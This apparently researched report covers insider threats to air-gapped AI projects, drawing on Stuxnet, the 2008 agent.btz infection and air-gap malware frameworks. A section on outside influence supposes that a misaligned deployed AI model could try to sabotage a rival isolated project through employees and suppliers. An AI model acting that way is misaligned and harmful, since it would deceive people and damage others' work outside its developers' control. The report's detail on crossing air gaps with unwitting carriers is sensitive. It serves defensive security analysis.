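# Insider compromise of air-gapped AI development

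## What are an air gap and an insider?

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected computer system and outside networks, so data crosses only when people carry it. Governments use air gaps for classified and military systems, and security specialists now propose them for developing the most capable AI models. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a site, a system or its information, including contractors and suppliers. An air gap blocks outsiders on the internet, but it does much less to stop insiders or what they carry in, as the spread of the Stuxnet program into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz showed.

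### Air gaps and what crosses them

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data "only manually, under human control". The definition therefore includes a person who moves the data, as in the glossary's example of someone carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another.

An air gap is a border around a network, and the computers behind it may be extensively connected to each other. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sketches an air-gapped network for AI work that could span several data centres and offices, with encrypted links between them and no links to the outside. An isolated project is an AI effort that keeps its training, research and model storage behind such a border.

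People, equipment and data still have to move in and out of isolated systems regularly. Software needs repairs as new flaws are found, and a machine with no connection cannot download them. Somebody has to copy each update onto removable media, such as a USB drive or disk, and, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes, carry it to the other system. When machines break, spare parts and repairers come in. An AI project also takes in chips, outside software and very large amounts of training data. Thiergart and colleagues compare this outside data to hardware components because the project needs both, and either can arrive with an attack already inside it. Visitors also come in, and staff return each day with whatever they have read and heard outside. Results have to leave the system for the project to be useful.

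Two controls regulate this traffic. A one-way link, or "data diode", is a mechanism, usually hardware, that lets data flow in only one direction. *One-way transfer device*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the fibre-optic isolator as a common example. A staffed transfer point is a station where people check material before it enters or leaves.

Cutting the traffic further is possible but makes the network harder to maintain. At the highest level of security in a study of how to protect AI models from theft by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. The study also lists digital access to air-gapped networks as one of 38 ways an attacker might get at a model. RAND's experts therefore treated the gap as an obstacle that a capable attacker can sometimes get past.

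### Insiders

The standard American definition of an insider comes from the national policy that followed President Obama's executive order of October 2011, which set up an interagency National Insider Threat Task Force. The policy, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a government resource, such as a building, a network, information or other personnel. The threat is that such a person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. A fact sheet from the task force lists sabotage among the possible harms, alongside espionage and terrorism.

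The policy counts contractors, subcontractors and consultants as employees. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also counts vendors, custodians and repair staff as insiders. It includes people who merely know how the organisation works and people who once had access, such as an engineer who left last year.

Shirey's glossary defines an inside attack as one that an authorised person starts, using their access in a way the owner did not approve. This definition fits an employee who steals, but it fits poorly when an employee installs a tampered part in good faith, because the attack began elsewhere and the employee was following instructions. The Task Force's wording includes "unwittingly", so it covers both employees regardless of intent. Someone who does harm without knowing it is an unwitting insider.

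Official lists mostly sort insiders by intent. When the concern is outside influence, it also helps to ask whose purpose the harm serves, which gives four kinds of insider.

- A recruited agent knowingly works for an outsider. CISA calls this a collusive threat and mentions criminals who recruit employees for fraud, espionage or the theft of intellectual property. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job.
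- A self-motivated insider also acts knowingly, but on their own account. CISA's examples include people who want to get even over a missed promotion or a dismissal, and people who take proprietary data in the hope of advancing a career.
- A deceived insider does what an outsider wants without realising it. The everyday case is the employee who opens an attachment in a fraudulent email.
- A careless insider serves nobody's purpose. They let a stranger follow them through a secure door, or lose a storage device. CISA notes that such people generally know the rules and choose to ignore them.

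*Categories of Insider Threats*, from the US intelligence and security association INSA, groups the deceived and the careless together as unintentional insiders, meaning people who, without malice, cause harm or substantially raise the probability of future harm. A careless act can therefore count before it causes any harm. The four kinds of insider also overlap in practice. A resentful employee may look for a buyer, and one person's careless habit may give a deceiver the opening they need.

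DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a US defence training sheet, rates unwitting insiders as potentially just as harmful as malicious ones. It also explains that insiders of any kind are hard to notice because ordinary access controls do not stop people who already have access, the damage can build up slowly, and colleagues may be reluctant to report one another. Background checks may also miss deceived insiders, because the checks look for debts, grievances and divided loyalties, and a deceived employee may have none of them.

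### What an AI developer has to protect

The most valuable single object is the set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND's study cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure fixed before training), which the weights might reveal. The weights of leading models run to terabytes, which makes their removal easier to notice or prevent.

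By contrast, a research idea such as an architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", in RAND's phrase, and an air gap cannot stop it from getting out that way. Many more people also need to know it. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. These are found in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of them can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

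Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so much of it was never secret, but they need assurance that nobody has tampered with it. Researchers also have to be able to trust that a training run produced the model they think it produced, and that the numbers from an experiment are real. CISA updated its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports a new warning that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters.

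Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the asset), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it works when needed), and Thiergart and colleagues set all three as aims for AI developers. Theft compromises confidentiality, while sabotage, meaning deliberate damage to a project's work or results, compromises integrity or availability. CISA's examples of sabotage include damaging equipment, deleting code and neglecting maintenance procedures. Somebody must intend the damage, but it need not be the insider, because a saboteur can work through an unsuspecting employee.

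The difference between theft and sabotage matters at an air gap because a thief has to get data out, while a saboteur only has to get something in. Stealing weights means moving a lot of data, so a defender can make theft harder by limiting the outward flow. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues uses a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area where the weights are stored, so that the weights stay there even if other defences fail. What a saboteur brings in need not be large. A one-way link that lets data in but not out would be an excellent guard against the theft of weights but would do very little against sabotage.

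### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study is also the source of the scale that most discussion of AI security now uses. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It defined each security level (SL) by the class of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

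- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

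RAND's scale first addresses insiders at SL3, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only SL2. Complete isolation is first required at SL5, where all weights except those in production use are kept on a network with no link to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. It cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations.

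The scale is rough. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also built the scale around the theft of weights and left the poisoning of training data out of its list of attacks, so meeting its benchmark for a given level shows more about a developer's defences against theft than against sabotage. Nevo, the study's lead author, has since called for a national programme to protect AI systems from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage" in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

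### Influence from outside the gap

A deployed model is an AI model used by people outside the company that made it, who may include the staff of competing developers. Suppose such a model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer or user did not intend, and one of those aims was to hold back a rival project behind an air gap. The model could not reach the isolated systems directly, because no network connects to them. It would have to act through people, either employees who use the model on the open side of the gap or suppliers whose goods and software others carry across. Could a deployed model influence or sabotage an isolated project this way, and which controls on people and procedures would guard against it?

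Two other problems resemble this one. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models have themselves become insiders, since some now run on classified US networks with authorised access to sensitive material. Those models are already behind the barrier and need no human carrier. The other problem is the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, which is the focus of the new AI material in CISA's updated guide, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Security Today's account mentions AI-written phishing messages and deepfakes, in which a human attacker uses AI as a tool. A deployed model that tried to influence a rival's staff would be outside the barrier, like CISA's attackers, but there might be no human attacker behind it.

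This report can draw only on published evidence, and the public record is incomplete. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. The known cases are therefore probably not a representative sample, since the best-hidden operations are missing. They can show that a certain kind of breach is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that a kind of breach is rare, or that a defence with no recorded failures has never failed.

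## How did Stuxnet reach the centrifuges at Natanz?

Stuxnet is a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in the late 2000s. The plant's control systems were air-gapped, so somebody had to carry the program in. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, although neither government has acknowledged involvement, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. Accounts still conflict on who carried it in and how much damage it did.

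### The target and the aim

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. At Natanz, Iran linked its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. The model it used, the IR-1, came from an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, spent three years studying the program and the plant, and his *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) explains that Iran never managed to run the IR-1 reliably. Iran compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by adding a protection system that cut a failing machine out of its cascade while the others kept running.

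*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) retells the origins of the operation, mostly from books by the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter. The Bush administration feared that Iran's enrichment would lead to a nuclear weapon. It disliked both of the responses it saw, which were to support an Israeli military strike or to keep negotiating and risk giving Iran time to expand. Bush reportedly told his staff that he needed a third option, and US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation. The operation, reportedly code-named Olympic Games, took several years to plan, with the CIA in overall charge.

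The attackers seem to have wanted to delay enrichment more than to destroy centrifuges. Langner infers from Stuxnet's design that they meant to shorten the centrifuges' working life and to make Iran's engineers doubt that they understood their own plant. Stuxnet could have wrecked hundreds of machines at once, but the engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Iran could also have replaced the machines, because in the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

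Before Stuxnet, saboteurs had supplied the Iranian programme with tampered mechanical and electrical parts. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a report from the Institute for Science and International Security, gives one example. A foreign intelligence service had reportedly sabotaged some Turkish power-control units at the Natanz pilot plant, with limited damage. Langner sees Stuxnet as the digital version of this approach. Sabotage by software also predated Stuxnet, as SecurityWeek reported in April 2026 in its coverage of Fast16, a program that tampered with the results of high-precision calculations.

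### Two accounts of the first entry

Zetter and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk published the first detailed account in September 2019. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* summarises the version in Modderkolk's newspaper, de Volkskrant. In 2004 the American and Israeli services asked the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, to find a way into Natanz. The AIVD set up two companies with Iranian employees, suitable references and a record of completed work. The first company never got inside, because the way it was set up made the Iranians suspicious. The second offered to install peripheral equipment and got in.

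In this account, the AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer, who visited the plant several times as a technician. He collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges, and the Americans and Israelis used it to adapt their program. Around September 2007, he carried the program in on a USB stick. Four intelligence sources, in the Netherlands and abroad, confirmed the Dutch contribution to de Volkskrant, and one of them called the Dutch route the most important way in.

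In January 2024, after two more years of work, de Volkskrant changed its account of who carried out the sabotage and named Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* reports that the newspaper spoke to dozens of people involved, 19 of whom worked for the AIVD or its military counterpart. The AIVD had recruited van Sabben in 2005. He worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there, so he had ordinary reasons to travel there. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, the program was on a water pump that van Sabben installed at Natanz.

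The pump is the weakest part of the story. It rests on one of de Volkskrant's sources, and Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, spoke to the newspaper but could not confirm the pump because the matter was still classified. SecurityWeek concludes that the carrier may have been a pump, a USB stick or both. The 2024 reporting named van Sabben instead of the Iranian engineer, but it did not clearly rule out the USB stick.

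The date is also somewhat uncertain. Both accounts put the entry in 2007, which fits with other evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that the earliest known form of the attack was active by late that year. But SecurityWeek places van Sabben's death in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack, while DutchNews.nl places it two years after. Either one outlet has made a mistake or the two are counting from different events.

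The bigger disagreement for insider risk is over what the engineer knew. The 2019 account describes someone who went in repeatedly to gather information for an intelligence service, which sounds like a knowing agent. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) relays the 2024 account, in which neither van Sabben nor the AIVD knew the details of the operation or the nature of the program. His family told de Volkskrant that he seemed to panic around the time of the attack, which suggests that he knew or guessed something. If the 2024 account is right, van Sabben was both a recruited agent and a deceived insider, since he had agreed to work for the Dutch service but may not have known what he was installing. Such an arrangement is attractive to the people running it because it limits what the carrier can reveal.

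The reports caused a political row in the Netherlands over who had approved the mission. DutchNews.nl reports that the government of Jan Peter Balkenende and the parliamentary committee on intelligence did not know of van Sabben's part. But according to Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran*, the government knew that he was working to sabotage the programme but did not know about a cyber weapon on this scale. On 26 January, the interior minister, Hugo de Jonge, answered questions from members of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2024). He neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that the services had worked under ministerial responsibility then as they did now, and that secrecy prevented him from giving details in public.

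Cybersecurity researcher Wouter Scherpenisse argued in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* that nobody can say with certainty that the AIVD took an active part. Its leaders very probably spoke to the responsible ministers if they knew about the operation, and otherwise had nothing to report.

Almost all of this comes from unnamed intelligence sources, and Aanonsen calls the record of the operation opaque and selective. Still, according to both rounds of reporting, the AIVD recruited an engineer with a plausible reason to be at Natanz, and this person brought the program in. Several sources support that claim, but there is much less support for the details of the device, the date and the engineer's state of mind.

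### The contractors who carried the later versions

Someone had to carry the first version of Stuxnet to the right computer. By 2009 the attackers were using a new version that could spread on its own within a trusted network, or between computers on USB sticks. Langner takes this as a sign that the attackers had either lost their direct route to people who worked on the plant's systems or now wanted to reach equipment installed by other companies, where they had no one to help them.

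NL Times reports that in 2009 and 2010 the attackers released the updated program at five Iranian companies that supplied industrial systems to nuclear sites. The companies' staff routinely brought laptops and USB sticks to Natanz for work, so they could carry the program in without being recruited. Albright and colleagues had suggested a similar route in 2010: Natanz personnel may have picked up the program on their own computers and unknowingly taken it to work on a removable drive.

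Langner considers the use of contractors to cross the air gap one of the most basic lessons of the case. The attackers infected the small engineering firms that served Natanz because these lacked the plant's strong defences. Eventually an engineer would carry an infected device past the guards, who had no reason to stop it, and connect it to the plant's most critical systems. Specialists in industrial security had discussed malicious insiders for years, but unwitting ones had been "completely off the radar", in Langner's words, although he believes they matter far more than the few who turn malicious. Schneier, in *More on Stuxnet*, called Langner's analysis definitive and quoted this argument at length.

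Langner made this argument in 2013, before either Dutch account appeared. According to those accounts, the first entry used a recruited agent, so Natanz does not show that unwitting carriers are enough by themselves. The attackers may have needed van Sabben, or someone like him, to learn how the plant worked before they could write a program that would do its job unattended. The later versions do suggest that an attacker who has that knowledge can manage with unwitting carriers. In both cases, Langner is right that filtering network traffic does little against a contractor who has permission to plug a laptop into a control cabinet. He was scathing about experts who recommended air gaps as the answer to Stuxnet.

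Contractors also explain how the program spread beyond Natanz. In Langner's reconstruction, the engineers who served Natanz carried the program to their other clients, such as cement plants. Those clients' other contractors carried it further, and remote connections between company networks eventually took it abroad. It reached roughly 100,000 computers. The program sent back information about the machines it infected, so the attackers could watch it spread and perhaps learn about other Iranian sites that the same contractors visited. Langner rejects the popular story that the program escaped in 2010 because of a programming error, after an engineer's laptop caught it from the plant's equipment. He considers this technically impossible.

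### Why operators took sabotage for ordinary breakdown

Centrifuges at Natanz broke often. Control room screens showed a grey dot for each machine that the protection system had shut off, and the dots were so routine that some appear in official press photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit. A few more would not have alarmed anybody. The early version of the attack also affected only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security observed that this limited scope could have allowed the attack to damage many centrifuges while leaving enough intact to avoid suspicion.

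The operators could not rely on their instruments either, because the control room kept showing normal readings while the program interfered with the machines. Aanonsen, following Sanger's reporting, writes that managers at Natanz became convinced that human error was to blame. This mistake helped the attackers, because managers who suspect their own staff will look into training and discipline and have less reason to examine the control system. Langner says that engineers call this kind of search "chasing a demon in the machine".

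At least one clue did not depend on the screens. The later version changed the speed of 164 or more centrifuges together, and Langner thinks experienced staff in the hall should have been able to hear it if they had taken off their ear protection. This suggests that it is useful to have a check that does not run through the same computers as everything else.

Anti-virus companies also took years to detect Stuxnet. In 2007 an unidentified person submitted a sample of the first version to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files. The sample looked like legitimate engineering software, and nobody recognised it as Stuxnet until about six years later, when researchers could compare it with the newer versions. The version that spread by itself was much easier to notice, but it had been circulating for at least a year when VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian company, found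 it in June 2010.

Iran seems to have learned much of what it knew about Stuxnet from outsiders. A former member of its computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed the published research. That August, the national telecommunications provider blocked Stuxnet from contacting the attackers' servers. This ended the attackers' control over it, but copies already inside the plant could keep working. According to Langner, the attackers could not have called off the attack even before then.

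Iranian officials played down Stuxnet's effects. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier and that vigilance had prevented any harm. Within a week President Ahmadinejad contradicted him, admitting that foreign software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

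### How many centrifuges broke, and how long was the delay?

The best figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz and reported every quarter on how many cascades were installed and running. In November 2009 they recorded a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. Albright and colleagues concluded from these reports that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that those centrifuges had broken.

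Officials close to the IAEA told the Institute that up to a tenth of the plant's centrifuges, or about 870, might fail in a normal year. If the 1,000 centrifuges all broke within the three months between inspectors' reports, the plant was losing them at more than four times the normal rate.

None of this proves that Stuxnet was responsible. Albright and colleagues considered whether a bad batch of components was to blame, but wondered why the machines would then have run for so long before failing. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of power-control equipment that Stuxnet searched for. They concluded that Stuxnet was "a reasonable explanation". In January 2011 USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* gave the Institute's estimate that about 2,000 centrifuges had broken from all causes since 2007, and listed poor manufacturing and assembly among the other possible reasons. At the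 end of 2010 Langner had expected the true toll from Stuxnet to be well above 1,000, but in 2013 he wrote that the actual outcome was unclear because nobody outside Iran knew how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet had infected.

Estimates of the delay vary even more. De Volkskrant wrote that the programme lost several years, and Langner put the setback at two. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that the Institute, in a February 2011 study, called the effect "significant" and said that the attack had "rattled the Iranians". But the same study found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium, which Iran could later enrich further for a weapon. Iran Times' *Stuxnet hit 'significant'* noted that PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster, quoted only the uranium finding.

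Iran quickly replaced the centrifuges it lost. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a Washington Post report, describes hundreds of new machines arriving despite international sanctions on nuclear equipment.

The strongest dissent came from Barzashka (2013), whose *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* called the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive". She argued that the 2009 version was badly timed and not very effective, and may even have helped Tehran. Datamation quotes her reasoning that Iran increased its nuclear potential while the world believed the programme had suffered a setback. Press coverage of her paper added that the attack exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed. A Cato Institute commentary notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271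 in 2013. It also cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thought Stuxnet caused a temporary slowdown in enrichment at best.

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The stockpile can grow every month while the plant produces less than it would have without sabotage. Albright and colleagues noted that output rose while the centrifuges were failing but stayed far below what the machines should have delivered. In the following months, Iran had to feed in more raw material to get the same amount of product. Albright and colleagues did not know whether Stuxnet was the cause.

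Measuring the delay requires knowing how quickly Iran would have expanded without interference, which can only be guessed. The inspectors' data are reasonably consistent with the Institute's view that expansion was slower in 2010, but they offer little support for a loss of several years. They also don't support the claim that Iran benefited overall, which depends on how much its engineers learned from the attack and what foreign governments would otherwise have done.

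### What the operation required

Langner argues that intelligence gathering, infiltration and, above all, testing required a state. In his view, a program this complicated could not have worked without trials on a functioning IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would have responded differently. Few organisations could build such a cascade in secret. He also estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, so an attacker who did not mind being noticed could have spent much less.

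The total cost is unknown. Hayden reportedly told one of de Volkskrant's sources that development took between $1 billion and $2 billion. Security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen told SecurityWeek they doubted the figure, and Cluley wrote in *Stuxnet* that it was hard to take seriously without an explanation of how it was calculated.

The attackers also knew the plant in great detail. Iran had never let the IAEA examine the control equipment closely enough to learn its exact type, and the agency did not know which power-control units the plant used. Albright and colleagues point out that if Natanz was the target, the attackers had information that the inspectors lacked. This knowledge could go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in its cascades, among other things, and Langner says that any such change would have made the first version of the attack useless.

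Langner warns against concluding that only states can carry out an attack like Stuxnet. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so someone who understands one plant knows a good deal about the next. He expected later attackers to choose these targets and accept cruder methods. Ordinary criminals don't target secret, one-of-a-kind sites in this way, but such sites still depend on outside firms.

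Even with a large budget and good intelligence, the attackers depended on people who could get into the site. The AIVD reportedly spent years on its two companies, and the Iranians turned the first one away because it seemed suspicious. In the published accounts, checking who the visitors were is the only defence at Natanz that clearly worked.

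## How have other isolated networks been breached?

Attackers have mostly breached other isolated networks with USB drives, which staff usually carried in without knowing they were infected. The best-documented case is the infection of the US military's classified networks in 2008, which took more than a year to clean up. Security companies have since described about 20 sets of malicious programs that can cross air gaps. Nearly all were designed for spying, so these cases are a better guide to theft than to sabotage.

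### The 2008 infection of US military networks

In October 2008 an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed an odd signal inside the military's secret network. It came from a program, agent.btz, that was trying to contact its makers for instructions. The program was a worm, meaning that it copied itself from machine to machine, and it spread on thumb drives. It had also infected a separate network for top-secret material. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post article, reconstructs the episode from interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew about it.

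William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, officially confirmed the breach in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that it began when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency for putting the program on the drive and called the incident "the most significant breach of U.S. military computers ever". Lynn later said that somebody had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, and that officials had not previously thought anyone could penetrate their classified networks.

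People who had worked on the clean-up doubted that spies were responsible. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reported that agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm, which the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007. One officer said that Russian hackers had used the code before, "but who knows?" Lynn told Shachtman that the program "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not discuss the evidence. He agreed that it was not a very capable threat, but thought this made the military's failure to stop it more worrying.

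Officials still disagreed a year later about the program's purpose. Some told Nakashima that Russian organised criminals might have written it to collect any records worth selling, while others had no doubt that its makers had aimed it at the Defense Department. Russia called the accusation groundless.

It is also uncertain how the worm got in. Nakashima's sources thought a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan, where most of the infections were, had probably used a thumb drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine. The worm had been circulating on the internet for months, and in June it had turned up on the military computers of a NATO government. Investigators collected thousands of thumb drives in search of the first infected one but never identified it. If the café account is right, a careless insider carried the worm in, and perhaps nobody had targeted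 the US military.

The air gap may still have limited the damage. According to Nakashima, officials found no evidence that agent.btz reached its controllers or delivered any secrets to them. Shachtman points out that the two classified networks had minimal connections to the public internet, so a program inside them would have struggled to send anything out. But one officer he interviewed said it was unclear whether information had escaped. The NSA noticed the program because it kept trying to contact its controllers. A program built only to do damage might not have needed to, and could have gone unnoticed for longer.

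The military called the clean-up Operation Buckshot Yankee. Within about a day of alerting their director, NSA staff had tested a way to make the program shut itself down. But technicians still had to find each infected computer, take it offline, clean it and reformat its hard drive. New infections declined in early 2009, although Shachtman says the whole effort took nearly 14 months. Poor records made the work harder. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were configured, and "couldn't get an answer in over a month".

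In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives throughout the department worldwide. The ban also covered digital cameras, handheld computers, printers and other equipment, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008*. The Pentagon partly lifted it in February 2010. Nakashima calls the ban the most controversial order of the operation, because many officers in the field relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. Their objections suggest that a ban on removable media needs to come with another way to do the same work, because staff otherwise have a strong reason to look for exceptions.

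### ESET's review of 17 frameworks

Agent.btz is one of 17 "frameworks", or sets of malicious programs that work together, in a review by the Slovak security company ESET (2021). The company compared every framework then known to target air-gapped networks, using research published by more than ten organisations and some analysis of its own. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, attacked Windows computers and served some form of espionage. ESET attributed them all to "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled groups that typically work for a state or with its backing.

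The figure of 17 counts toolkits, and a single toolkit can breach many networks or none. Researchers know three of the 17 only from the leaked Vault 7 documents, and ESET had no samples to analyse. The evidence for others also has gaps. Schneier reports in *Ramsay Malware* that ESET could not work out how the operators of the Ramsay framework got stolen data back from isolated machines.

Stuxnet is on the list even though its purpose was sabotage. ESET classed it as espionage because it also collected information about engineering projects on the computers it infected, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*. The review acknowledges sabotage "at least in one case", and the finding that all 17 frameworks served espionage does not rule out that some also did other harm.

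The finding also partly reflects what ESET chose to count. ESET defined "air-gapped malware" as malware with a hidden offline channel that carries information from the isolated system to the attacker, whether or not the channel also runs the other way. This definition would exclude a program that someone carried in and that did its damage without reporting back. The review is therefore weak evidence that sabotage across air gaps is rare.

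ESET's most useful distinction for insider risk is between connected and offline malware frameworks. In a connected framework, the attackers first infect a computer that has internet access, often with an ordinary malicious email. Staff who use the same USB drive on both sides of the gap then carry the malware in and the stolen files out. They are unwitting insiders whom the attackers never have to meet.

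Offline frameworks, which involve no internet-connected computer, are rarer. ESET concluded that everything about them pointed to an operator or collaborator on the ground, who prepared a drive, took it to the isolated machine and collected the results. Sometimes this person also had to start the program deliberately. Vetting and supervision might catch such a collaborator.

Only about half of the frameworks let attackers send new instructions to a program once it was inside the network. The others could only carry out tasks their makers had chosen in advance, usually finding and copying certain files.

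Academic researchers have also shown that an infected computer can leak data across an air gap without a drive, for example through sound, light or heat. Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has demonstrated many of these techniques. They matter less here because they work only after somebody has got a malicious program past the gap. They also mainly get data out, which a saboteur may not need to do. ESET knew of alleged uses in real attacks but of none that researchers had publicly analysed and confirmed. It advised defenders to block the methods that attackers have used before turning to these.

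### Cases published since the review

In 2024 ESET described two campaigns against air-gapped systems by GoldenJackal, an espionage group that the security company Kaspersky had made public a year earlier. ESET had detected the group's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019, and again in July 2021. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly attacked a national government organisation in an EU country with a new toolset. ESET considered it quite unusual for one group to build and use two toolsets for air-gapped systems within five years.

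The group tailored its tools to these victims. It built at least one program solely for the embassy. In the European campaign, a program discarded stolen emails from a list of uninteresting senders, many of which sent newsletters and press releases. ESET thought the attackers must have been operating for some time to compile such a list.

The attackers' initial way in is unknown for both campaigns. At the embassy, ESET saw some of the tools running on an internet-connected computer and inferred that another program, which it never observed, had copied files from the isolated machines. The evidence that GoldenJackal built tools to cross air gaps is strong, but the account of what happened on the isolated machines is partly a reconstruction. ESET did not link the group to any state. It saw one term in the code as a possible sign that the developers spoke Russian, but had little confidence in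 it.

In the most recent case, the American security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by the North Korean state-backed group APT37 in December 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes one program that spread to new computers on removable media and another that used the media to carry commands into isolated networks and data out of them. Other tools in the campaign could record keystrokes, sound and video. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that five of the six tools were new to researchers.

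The attackers hid their first program behind an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Park infers that the intended victim may have been interested in North Korean views. He names no isolated site that the group entered, so the campaign is better evidence of APT37's intentions than of its success. Still, a state-backed group evidently thought USB attacks were worth developing further 17 years after agent.btz.

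### An experiment with dropped drives

These attacks work only if somebody connects a drive. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested how readily people connect strangers' drives in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. In April 2015 they left 297 drives around the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, in 30 places, including car parks, corridors and classrooms. Some drives were unlabelled, some had keys attached, some had a return address, and others were labelled "confidential" or "final exam solutions". The files on them were harmless, but opening one on a computer with internet access alerted the researchers.

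People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). The first drive was connected within six minutes, and the median time was 6.9 hours. The study puts the share of drives that people connected at between 45% and 98%, since someone could have connected a drive without opening a file. However, it also reports that people returned 36 of the drives without connecting them, which would lower the upper limit to about 86%.

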